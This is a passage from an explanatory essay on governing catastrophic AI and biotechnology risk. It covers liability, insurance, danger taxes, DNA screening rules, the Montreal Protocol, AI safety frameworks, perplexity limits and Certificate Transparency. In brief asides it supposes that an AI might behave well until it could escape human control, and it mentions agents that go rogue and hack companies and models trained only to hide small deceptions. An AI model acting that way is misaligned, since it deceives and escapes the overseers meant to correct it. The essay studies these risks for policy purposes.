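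This works better the more near misses there are for every catastrophe. If there are 1,000, the company in the example would owe a thousandth of the $1 trillion for each one, or $1 billion, which it could pay. With its 1 percent chance of catastrophe, it would have ten near misses on average and owe $10 billion in total, the full expected harm. If there are only 10 near misses per catastrophe, it would owe $100 billion for each, ten times what it is worth.

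A court would need to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened, and Weil calls for research on how to do this. Warnings may also be rare, since a more capable AI might behave well until it could escape human control. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the victim's actual losses. A $5 million injury would therefore rarely lead to more than $45 million in punitive damages.

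Companies might also learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe. For example, a developer could train its AI to avoid small, visible deceptions without fixing the underlying cause. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a danger. He wants damages to depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is the right principle, but judges would have to know whether one prevents the other, and AI researchers often don't know that themselves.

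Developers could hide near misses, although whistleblower protection would make that harder. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls after-the-fact liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because society relies heavily on developers to discover and understand the risks. A developer that investigates a danger thoroughly also creates evidence that victims can use against it.

Ramakrishnan and two colleagues earlier suggested that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Who is right depends partly on how often catastrophes give warning. Weil accepts that if warnings prove unlikely, governments may need to approve AI models before release, as they do with drugs.

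### Bills for and against liability

In October 2026, the Trump administration favored existing liability law over new safety rules, but few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent goes rogue (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Senator Josh Hawley wanted developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so this standard might not help the victims of a company that was merely careless. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a test written for human defendants. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

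Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That description fits an AI agent that hacks a company on its own. It is less clear whether the clause would cover a customer who deliberately used a model to attack someone. The bill would also impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to the sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer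 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

States are considering opposite approaches to liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, wrote a model state bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. It would also void contracts that shift the cost to someone else and stop developers from forcing victims into private arbitration. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would instead protect developers from liability for "critical harms" they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

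The Illinois bill would reward companies for publishing their safety plans, but it would weaken their incentive to make those plans work where a failure would do the most damage. The bill's critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of $1 billion or more.

### Insurers as inspectors

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Suppose the $10 billion company has to buy $50 billion of coverage. If it has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the insurer needs $500 million a year to break even. If better safeguards lower the chance to 0.2 percent, the insurer needs only $100 million, so the company could save up to $400 million a year on premiums. Without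 insurance, the same safeguards would lower the company's expected loss by only $80 million a year.

An insurer can also inspect the company and refuse to cover reckless projects. But to reward safety, it has to know which developers are safer, and it has no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from. If it charges careful and careless developers the same price, the incentive to be careful disappears. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* argues that insurance would still improve incentives at companies with little capital, but it acknowledges gaps, including companies that can't pay and losses that hit many policyholders at once.

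Simultaneous losses can bankrupt an insurer. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about ten a year and almost never more than 25, so $250 million in reserves is almost always enough. If all the customers use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs 40 times as much money in reserve.

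### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Private insurers in the 1950s offered only $60 million of coverage per plant, too little to reassure the companies that would build the plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added up to $500 million from the government and capped the industry's liability. Today, private insurance pays for the first $500 million of damage from an accident. All reactor operators then share the cost of further damage, paying up to roughly $160 million for each reactor they own, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

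The system easily covered the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which cost insurers about $71 million, but it couldn't cover a disaster like the one at Fukushima. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation and cleanup outside that plant would cost more than 13 trillion yen, several times the size of the American pool.

Weil argues that capping liability makes sense for compensating victims, but not for preventing catastrophes, because operators have no financial reason to avoid damage above the cap. American nuclear power has nevertheless been much safer than coal. Federal safety rules and inspections probably account for much of this, so the record is weak evidence of what insurance would do on its own. Weil also thinks that the rules and the liability system together stifled the industry, and that regulators know far less about making advanced AI safe than about making reactors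 safe.

### What AI insurance covers

Insurers have so far treated AI cautiously. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. If a business's insurer adopts them, its general liability policy may no longer pay when a chatbot harms someone.

Other insurers sell coverage for limited failures. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial test. These losses are easy to insure because they are small and measurable. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, which is 0.03 percent of the $1 trillion catastrophe in the example.

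Catastrophe bonds can raise money from investors willing to take risks that insurers avoid. Investors put up money in advance and earn high interest, but they lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. If developers had to issue these bonds, the money would be available after a disaster even if the developer went bankrupt, and riskier developers would have to pay more interest. Investors would need to judge the risk, and everyone involved would have to agree on what counts as the disaster.

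The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how hard it can be to define what triggers a payment. The bank sold $320 million of them in 2017. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without triggering a payment, because too few died in any other country. Covid triggered a payment of about $196 million, but only at the end of March 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

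### A tax on danger

A government could also charge companies for the risks they create, whether or not anything goes wrong. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Nielsen suggests that an "AI danger tax" might resemble a carbon tax, and that AI companies could also pay for harms from the open models they release. Because companies pay in advance, the tax still works if a catastrophe would bankrupt them.

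The tax authority has to know how dangerous each activity is. A 2024 review of 21 carbon-pricing schemes found that they lowered emissions by 5 to 21 percent, but officials can calculate a power plant's emissions from the fuel it burns. They have no comparable way to measure the chance that an AI model will help someone start a pandemic. If experts' estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1 percent, the tax on a model that might cause $1 trillion in damage could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. The authority could tax computing power, which is easier to measure, but careful and careless developers would then pay the same rate. Nielsen also points out that AI models can greatly benefit people who don't pay for them, and a tax might reduce those benefits.

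### Paying for protection

Rewards can work with much less information about danger. A company that offers a bug bounty pays anyone who reports a security flaw in its software, and only has to confirm that the flaw is real. In a 2013 study, Matthew Finifter and two other computer scientists found that Google had paid about $580,000 over three years for flaws in its Chrome browser. The bounties turned up about a quarter of the flaws Google fixed, for roughly the cost of one security engineer.

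AI has made it more work to identify reports of real flaws. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, but stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Fewer than one in 20 reports described a real flaw in 2025, down from more than three in 20 before. Having to read every report can leave developers less time to fix problems.

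A prize lets a funder pay for a result without choosing in advance who will achieve it. In 2025 the US defense research agency DARPA awarded $4 million to the winner of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA could judge the contest because it knew where the planted flaws were. Weil suggests prizes for breakthroughs in AI safety, but judges would find it much harder to tell whether an advanced AI was safe.

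In an advance purchase commitment, buyers promise to buy a product once somebody makes it. Donors pledged $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and the economist Michael Kremer and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the vaccinations had saved 700,000 lives. Those vaccines were already close to completion, so the program is better evidence that a commitment can expand production than that it can lead to an invention. Buyers have to specify what they want and choose a price that attracts manufacturers without wasting money. A cheap respirator good enough for the worst pandemics could suit this approach, because laboratories can measure how well it filters air.

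Quadratic funding needs no central judge of what to buy. To find a project's total funding, the organizers add up the square roots of the donations and square the sum:

*total = (√donation 1 + √donation 2 + ...)²*

If 100 people give $1 each, a sponsor adds $9,900, so the project receives $10,000. If one person gives $100, the sponsor adds nothing. In practice, organizers scale down the matching when the sponsor's money runs short. They also have to check that the 100 donors are different people, because one person with 100 fake accounts could collect the same match. Gitcoin, a platform that uses this method, has distributed more than $60 million, mostly for open-source software, but that total doesn't measure how much the money improved safety.

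Donors may also be poor judges of value. Buterin cites a study in which people said they would pay roughly $80 whether it saved 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. This is why jurors in his "deep funding" scheme only compare projects with each other. Under another method, a small group of experts decides which projects to pay for past results, but he says this gives more weight to personal ties with them.

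Large donors can skip these mechanisms and choose projects themselves. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against risks from AI. It didn't say how much would go to each. Much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so its funding for protection depends partly on the success of a company that creates some of the risk. Independent donors and juries would make the defenses less dependent on one company's finances and priorities.

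### Incentives without a court

Liability and compulsory insurance need courts, and taxes need an authority that can collect them. None of these requires the state to watch private individuals, because lawsuits begin with a victim's complaint, and insurers and tax officials examine companies. Purchase commitments and voluntary insurance are contracts, so they usually depend on courts too, although a sponsor can make them less dependent by giving the money to an independent trustee at the start. Bounties, prizes and matched donations need only a sponsor with a reputation for paying.

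Incentives that don't rely on courts mostly reward people for doing good. They can't make a careless company pay for the danger it creates, though customers can refuse to buy from it, and if enough do, they could push an industry toward safety. After some of its largest grants went to social media influencers, Gitcoin tried a penalty Buterin had suggested, which let people pay $1 to reduce the money a project would receive. Buterin wrote that "lots of people hated it", in a passage Nielsen quotes. He concluded that decentralized groups find it much harder to respond to harms than to reward benefits.

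However, a developer could move to a country with weaker liability laws. Victims elsewhere might win in court but collect nothing if the developer had no assets in their country. Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

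## Can shared safety standards hold when no one can impose them?

A developer can escape a country's courts by moving abroad, but it still needs customers, suppliers and skilled staff, and they may expect the same precautions wherever it goes. A safety standard spells out those precautions. No world authority can impose such a standard on every laboratory or AI company, but shipping lines and phone makers follow many rules that no world government wrote, mostly because ignoring them would cost money.

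### Why companies follow voluntary rules

Compatibility is the most reliable reason to adopt a standard voluntarily. Shipping companies adopted standard-sized containers because an odd-sized box wouldn't fit other companies' cranes and trucks. Safety standards rarely have this advantage. For example, DNA from a careless supplier works as well as DNA from a careful one. A powerful intermediary can sometimes create a similar incentive. In July 2018, Google's Chrome browser began labeling all unencrypted websites "not secure", which gave site owners a reason to encrypt even if they didn't care about their visitors' privacy.

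Large buyers can refuse to deal with careless suppliers. Reputation matters too, especially when one company's scandal would scare away its competitors' customers, because those competitors then have a reason to press the company to behave better. Scientists depend on colleagues for jobs, grants and publication, so a professional norm can restrain them without a law.

Governments often eventually turn a voluntary rule into law. By then, companies have tested it, and those that comply want their competitors to bear the same cost.

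### How DNA companies wrote their own rules

Companies that make DNA to order have gone through most of these steps. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and had it sent to a house in London. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the industry probably took the story as a warning about its public image.

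Three years later the industry nearly settled on a weak rule. German firms had drafted a code under which experts would examine any order that resembled a dangerous sequence. Two of the largest manufacturers then proposed a fully automatic check, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already screened more thoroughly, and the two companies dropped the proposal within months. In November 2009 they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol closely resembled the German code. Members screen every order and every customer, have an expert review possible matches, keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders.

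The US health department published its own draft guidance eight days later and a final version in 2010. It was voluntary, and some companies considered it weaker than what they were already doing. A 2015 study found that compliance was widespread anyway.

Falling prices have put pressure on the arrangement. If an expert's review costs $50, that is a tenth of the price of a $500 order but half the price of a $100 order. Free software can relieve some of this pressure. Examples include SecureDNA, which compares encrypted orders with an encrypted list of hazards, and the Common Mechanism, an open-source program from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organization launched in 2024. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that companies drew up their hazard lists independently, so one company may miss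 what another would flag. A shared baseline reduces those differences.

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO 20688-2, which covers screening orders and identifying customers, but only for double-stranded DNA. The standard is voluntary, but Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect suppliers to favor a single certificate that several countries recognize. They think buyers' rules, ISO standards and trade agreements could together spread screening around the world without a treaty.

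### From guidance to law

The United States has moved toward compulsory screening unevenly. A 2024 framework, due to take effect in April 2025, required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they were screening. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement by August, but the White House didn't issue it until November 5, 2026, so researchers spent 18 months unsure which rules applied. The IGSC's protocol didn't depend on the White House, which is an advantage of having more than one source of rules.

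The new U.S. DNA screening policy is stricter than the one it replaces. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that NIST will send them test orders. The software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, so investigators can learn of a refused order before the customer tries another company.

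| | Rule in late 2026 | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility for more |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue |
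| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None |

The American policy relies on buyers to demand screening. If screening costs a supplier $300,000 a year and the supplier keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, screening pays for itself once it brings in more than $1.5 million a year in sales to federally funded customers. The same calculation applies wherever the supplier is based. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already belong to the IGSC, although China has no national screening rule.

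A supplier with only private customers has no such reason to screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that private funders pay for about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole American market, and major DNA companies have endorsed such legislation. Their support is partly self-interested, since firms that screen now compete with firms that avoid the expense. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies could also benefit from rules that small ones can't afford to follow.

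Money may also be a problem for the government. NIST has to write the standards, verify the software and test the suppliers, but only if it has the funding.

### One careless supplier

The protection DNA screening offers depends largely on the least careful supplier, and careless suppliers may be easy to find. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 companies worldwide are known to supply synthetic DNA, and that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so.

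Tests have found gaps even among companies that do screen. In a 2024 test, 36 of 38 companies supplied DNA that better screening would have stopped, though the IGSC called the test misleading. A 2025 study in *Science* found weaknesses in some screening software. After a repair, the software flagged all but 3 percent of the dangerous test orders.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio's goal of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. If there were still 700 suppliers, up to 140 might not. The group also wants policies that leave criminals unsure which suppliers those are. A criminal who had to guess would run into screening about four times in five, and could be reported on the first attempt. This uncertainty makes security depend more on the average supplier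 and less on the weakest one. But secrecy about compliance also weakens the pressure of reputation, because customers can't reward careful companies if they can't tell which ones they are.

Many suppliers outside the system aren't resisting it. Zakaria and colleagues say that governments in low- and middle-income countries have often not yet considered the issue. Free software and technical help could bring in such suppliers more cheaply than penalties would.

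### DNA printers in the laboratory

A DNA supplier can improve its screening quickly, but a benchtop synthesizer, which prints DNA in the laboratory, may stay in use for years, change owners and never connect to the internet.

The new American policy requires such machines to refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Because the machine won't run without the check, compliance is built in, somewhat as compatibility is built into a shipping container. However, the policy doesn't cover machines already in use. The journalist 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that it encourages manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them but doesn't require it. Any machine without the check could still be misused until it wears out.

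### Asilomar and mirror life

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves before any government acted. A voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research in 1974 led to a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 140 participants, mostly biologists, agreed to let most of the work resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they couldn't survive outside the lab. The participants also agreed to postpone a few experiments.

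The norm lasted because funders adopted it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations and made following them a condition of its grants. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon required private laboratories to follow them. The physician Martin Cline lost federal grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval. The NIH also relaxed the guidelines as experiments proved safer than people had feared, so scientists had little reason to break them.

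Asilomar did not restrain governments that worked in secret. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a hidden program to use genetic engineering for weapons. The organizers had left biological warfare off the agenda.

The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Many molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, warning that immune systems might not recognize such a bacterium and natural predators might not control it. They asked scientists not to create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders not to support the attempt. Some of them had been working toward mirror cells. The group thought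 making one was at least a decade away.

Researchers discussed the warning at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 and at later conferences in Paris and Manchester. Few defended building a mirror bacterium. Deciding which earlier steps to avoid is harder, because individual mirror molecules could serve as useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life |
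|---|---|---|
| When scientists acted | As the experiments became possible | At least a decade ahead, by their own estimate |
| What they gave up | Months of promising work | A distant goal with few immediate uses |
| How long restraint must last | Until laboratories had adequate precautions | Indefinitely, unless evidence shows it is safe |
| Main source of pressure | Grant conditions, then local law | Colleagues' opinions and funders' choices |

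Researchers have given up little by not creating mirror life so far, so their restraint is weak evidence that they would hold back if there were a commercial incentive to proceed. Every laboratory would also have to hold back. Funders could make this restraint more likely to last by agreeing now on which steps to forbid, while few people's careers depend on taking them.

### Trade and the ozone layer

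The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had to overcome commercial interests. Refrigerators and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer. A country that kept making CFCs could save money while other countries repaired the ozone layer.

The Montreal Protocol removed much of the advantage of staying out by restricting trade. From 1990, members couldn't import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to those countries. Members also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these restrictions made the treaty self-enforcing, because staying out became more expensive with every country that joined.

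Suppose one of 100 countries would save $60 million a year by staying out of a shared safety standard, but would lose $1 million a year in trade for each member. By staying out, it would gain $20 million if there were 40 members and lose $20 million if there were 80. Once membership passes 60, every country in the same position does better to join, and each one that joins raises the cost of staying out for the rest. If members offer $20 million a year toward the cost of switching, the threshold falls to 40.

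The real treaty also used payments. A fund helped poorer countries replace CFCs, and the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. China and India joined only after members agreed to create the fund. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty, so members rarely had to carry out the threat to restrict trade.

Members also had an incentive to carry out the threat, because their own chemical companies were developing substitutes and stood to gain if cheaper foreign CFCs disappeared from the market. Outsiders have less reason to believe a trade ban will be enforced if it mainly hurts the countries that impose it.

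The treaty didn't prevent all cheating, but outsiders could detect it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising. Because the gas drifted across borders, other researchers could use air samples from Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China without needing access to factories. Emissions then fell sharply.

### AI companies' promises

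AI development leaves no sign as easy to detect as a gas in the air. Its main voluntary standards are safety frameworks, in which developers publish the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will use if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by May 2024, when 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to do the same. California then made part of this practice law, and since January 2026 large developers there have had to publish a framework and follow it.

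AI developers' safety policies resemble early DNA screening, except that the DNA companies agreed on a common procedure, while each AI developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them. In 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That would protect it from losing business to a careless rival, but if every developer had the same policy, the first to drop a safeguard could free the others to drop theirs.

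The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, November 2026) tried to bring developers and governments together. Its signers promise a common framework for testing the most advanced models and managing their risks. Developers also agree to create ways to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk."

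Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), according to Government.nl. The governments include France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The text sets no common limit on what a model may do, no deadline and no penalty. The signers promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized, but this promise means little in a country that has none. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacks teeth. The criticism is fair, but the IGSC also began with promises among willing companies. The planned shared tests could become the basis for a later law or purchasing rule.

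The missing signers are a bigger weakness. A company that stays out faces no penalty and avoids the expense of outside evaluation. The governments that signed could require the tests for any advanced model sold in their countries. Google and Meta would then have to submit to the tests or give up those customers, much as DNA suppliers must screen orders to sell to federally funded laboratories.

### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

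Three weeks later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a stronger standard. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

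To measure perplexity, a tester shows the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (Real models predict fragments of words.) The result is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

*perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(1/n)*

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three correct words, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the agreement would set a minimum perplexity for each model until its developer had shown that the safeguards were ready.

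Perplexity is attractive because it gives companies a single number for comparing their models on the same text, without having to agree on a long list of dangerous abilities. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

Such a limit would give developers a reason to seek a bad score, which is much easier to produce than a good one. Suppose a model gives each correct word a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. If its developer mixes the predictions equally with random guesses from a huge vocabulary, the probability falls to about 1/4 and the perplexity rises to about 4. The developer can remove the random guesses after the test, and the model will be as capable as before. An inspector who could examine the model would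 catch this trick, but might miss subtler choices made during training.

Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit might therefore change how companies build powerful AI more than it slows them down.

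Kaplan works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, but the objection doesn't depend on that. Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. Perplexity could still be one useful warning sign among several, especially if outside testers chose the text and kept it secret, but passing the test shouldn't be enough to show that a model is safe to release.

### What the lasting standards had in common

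| Standard | What an outsider loses | How others can find a violation | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade with every member | Air samples | Every country joined, and scientists exposed a major violation |
| Asilomar rules | Research grants | Colleagues and local safety committees | Held in publicly funded research, but not in a secret weapons program |
| DNA screening | Sales to federally funded buyers, once the US policy takes full effect | Test orders | Widespread among large suppliers, patchy elsewhere |
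| Mirror life | Colleagues' respect, and probably funding | Publications and grant applications | No known attempt to defy it, but little temptation yet |
| Paris Call | Nothing | Mostly what developers disclose | Too new to judge |
| Perplexity limit | Nothing so far | Tests that developers could game | Only a proposal |

The standards that held put those who stayed outside at a disadvantage, and others could discover violations without relying on the violator's word. They also defined violations in terms that were hard to dispute. A chemical test can show whether a gas is CFC-11, whereas experts can disagree about whether an AI model's safeguards are adequate.

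Those who complied also gave up little. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and biologists could continue most of their experiments. An AI company that stops at a capability limit may have nothing comparable to sell while a competitor moves ahead, so it would need much better evidence that the competitor had stopped too.

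## Who does the overseeing if not a central state?

Companies are more likely to keep to a safety standard if they believe their competitors do too, so someone has to check. One powerful inspector could do this but would need an inspector of its own, a problem Trask and colleagues call recursive oversight. Polycentric governance divides the work among several overlapping and independent bodies, each of which makes or enforces some of the rules. Much of the evidence that this can work comes from pastures, forests and irrigation canals.

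### Neighbors who count cows

Economists often expected people who share a pasture to ruin it, because a herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit and bears only part of the damage. They usually recommended private ownership or government control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities that had managed for centuries without either. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred people from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money, and neighbors could check whether people followed the rule by counting cows.

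Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, disputes the presumption that governments always protect shared resources better than their users do. In Nepal, canals run by farmers were generally in better repair than those run by government agencies, and the farmers using them generally grew more rice. In laboratory games, players who could talk to one another overharvested less, even though nothing bound them to keep their promises.

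In Ostrom's earlier research on American police, small and medium-sized departments patrolled at least as well as large ones, but crime laboratories worked better when they served a wide area. A polycentric system can therefore include some large bodies.

Elinor Ostrom identified eight conditions that lasting institutions tended to share, and a 2010 review of 91 studies by Michael Cox and two colleagues found them well supported. Three of these conditions matter most for dangerous technology.

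| Condition | In a village | Where it carries over | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the pasture | DNA suppliers, makers of AI chips | Open-weight models, published instructions for making a pathogen |
| Monitors answerable to users | Villagers hire the guard or take turns | Companies that suffer from one another's carelessness | Risks that fall mainly on outsiders |
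| Graduated sanctions | A small fine first, exclusion for repeat offenders | Late reports, sloppy customer checks | A single irreversible release |

Fewer companies develop the most advanced AI than there are farmers on many irrigation canals, so the number of participants isn't the main obstacle to cooperation. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that cooperation follows a similar logic at the local and global scales, and that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation.

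Answerable monitors are harder to reproduce for catastrophic technologies. In a village, the people who use the pasture also suffer if it fails, so a guard who answers to them has reason to be strict. Most potential victims of an engineered virus or advanced AI have no connection to the laboratory or company that develops it, so a monitor who answered only to AI developers would answer to the people who gain from the risk.

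Graduated sanctions depend on the community surviving the first offense. A pasture recovers from a few extra cows, and the offender learns from a small fine that someone is watching. Graduated sanctions can't work for the release of a pandemic virus, but regulators can still penalize the lapses that make a release more likely.

In *Design Principles for Global Commons*, Stern (2011) concluded that Ostrom's conditions largely apply to global resources and the risks of new technologies, but need some changes. In his view, applying them widens the choice of remedies, because self-governing institutions outside government can supplement treaties, regulation and taxes.

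### A public record of web certificates

Certificate Transparency shows how this can work for a global technology. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate, issued by a company called a certificate authority, that confirms the site belongs to the bank. Browsers trust many authorities, most of which can issue a certificate for any website, so web security is a weakest-link good. In 2011 a hacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and created more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

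Google engineers responded with a system that makes false certificates hard to hide:

1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to public logs run by several organizations.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, which commits its operator to adding the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the receipts to the certificate.
4. The visitor's browser looks for receipts from at least two logs and rejects a certificate without them.
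5. Independent monitors read the logs and alert website owners to certificates they didn't request.
6. If an authority has misbehaved, browser makers can stop trusting it.

Like the public log in transparent decryption, these logs are append-only, so nobody can secretly change or remove an old entry. Software computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one remains. Changing any certificate would change the final fingerprint. To prove that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one, its operator has to supply only about 30 fingerprints, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one.

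An operator could still cheat by showing different versions of the log to different people. Monitors can catch this only if they compare the final fingerprints they each receive.

Google's treatment of Symantec, once one of the largest certificate authorities, shows how graduated sanctions work. In 2015 Google found logged certificates that Symantec had issued for Google's domains without permission. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. After finding further failures, Google announced in 2017 that its Chrome browser would gradually stop accepting Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business that year, and Chrome completed the phase-out in 2018.

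Anyone can monitor the certificate logs, but only a handful of companies can punish a certificate authority. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which authorities the main browsers trust. Chrome has roughly two thirds of the world's browser use, so an authority it rejects can sell almost no certificates. In the Symantec case, Google was both the injured party and the one deciding the penalty. The browser makers compete with one another and publish much of their reasoning, which restrains them somewhat, but website owners and visitors can't vote them out.

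Other technologies would need an equivalent of the browser makers. Large research funders can play that role for DNA suppliers. For AI, the few companies that make advanced chips or rent out computing power are in a similar position, although they earn money from the developers they would have to punish.

A public log also helps only if somebody reads it. Starting in February 2024, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, which itself runs logs and offers monitoring. Cloudflare didn't notice until September 2025. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and most browsers didn't trust Fina anyway.

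### Half a second

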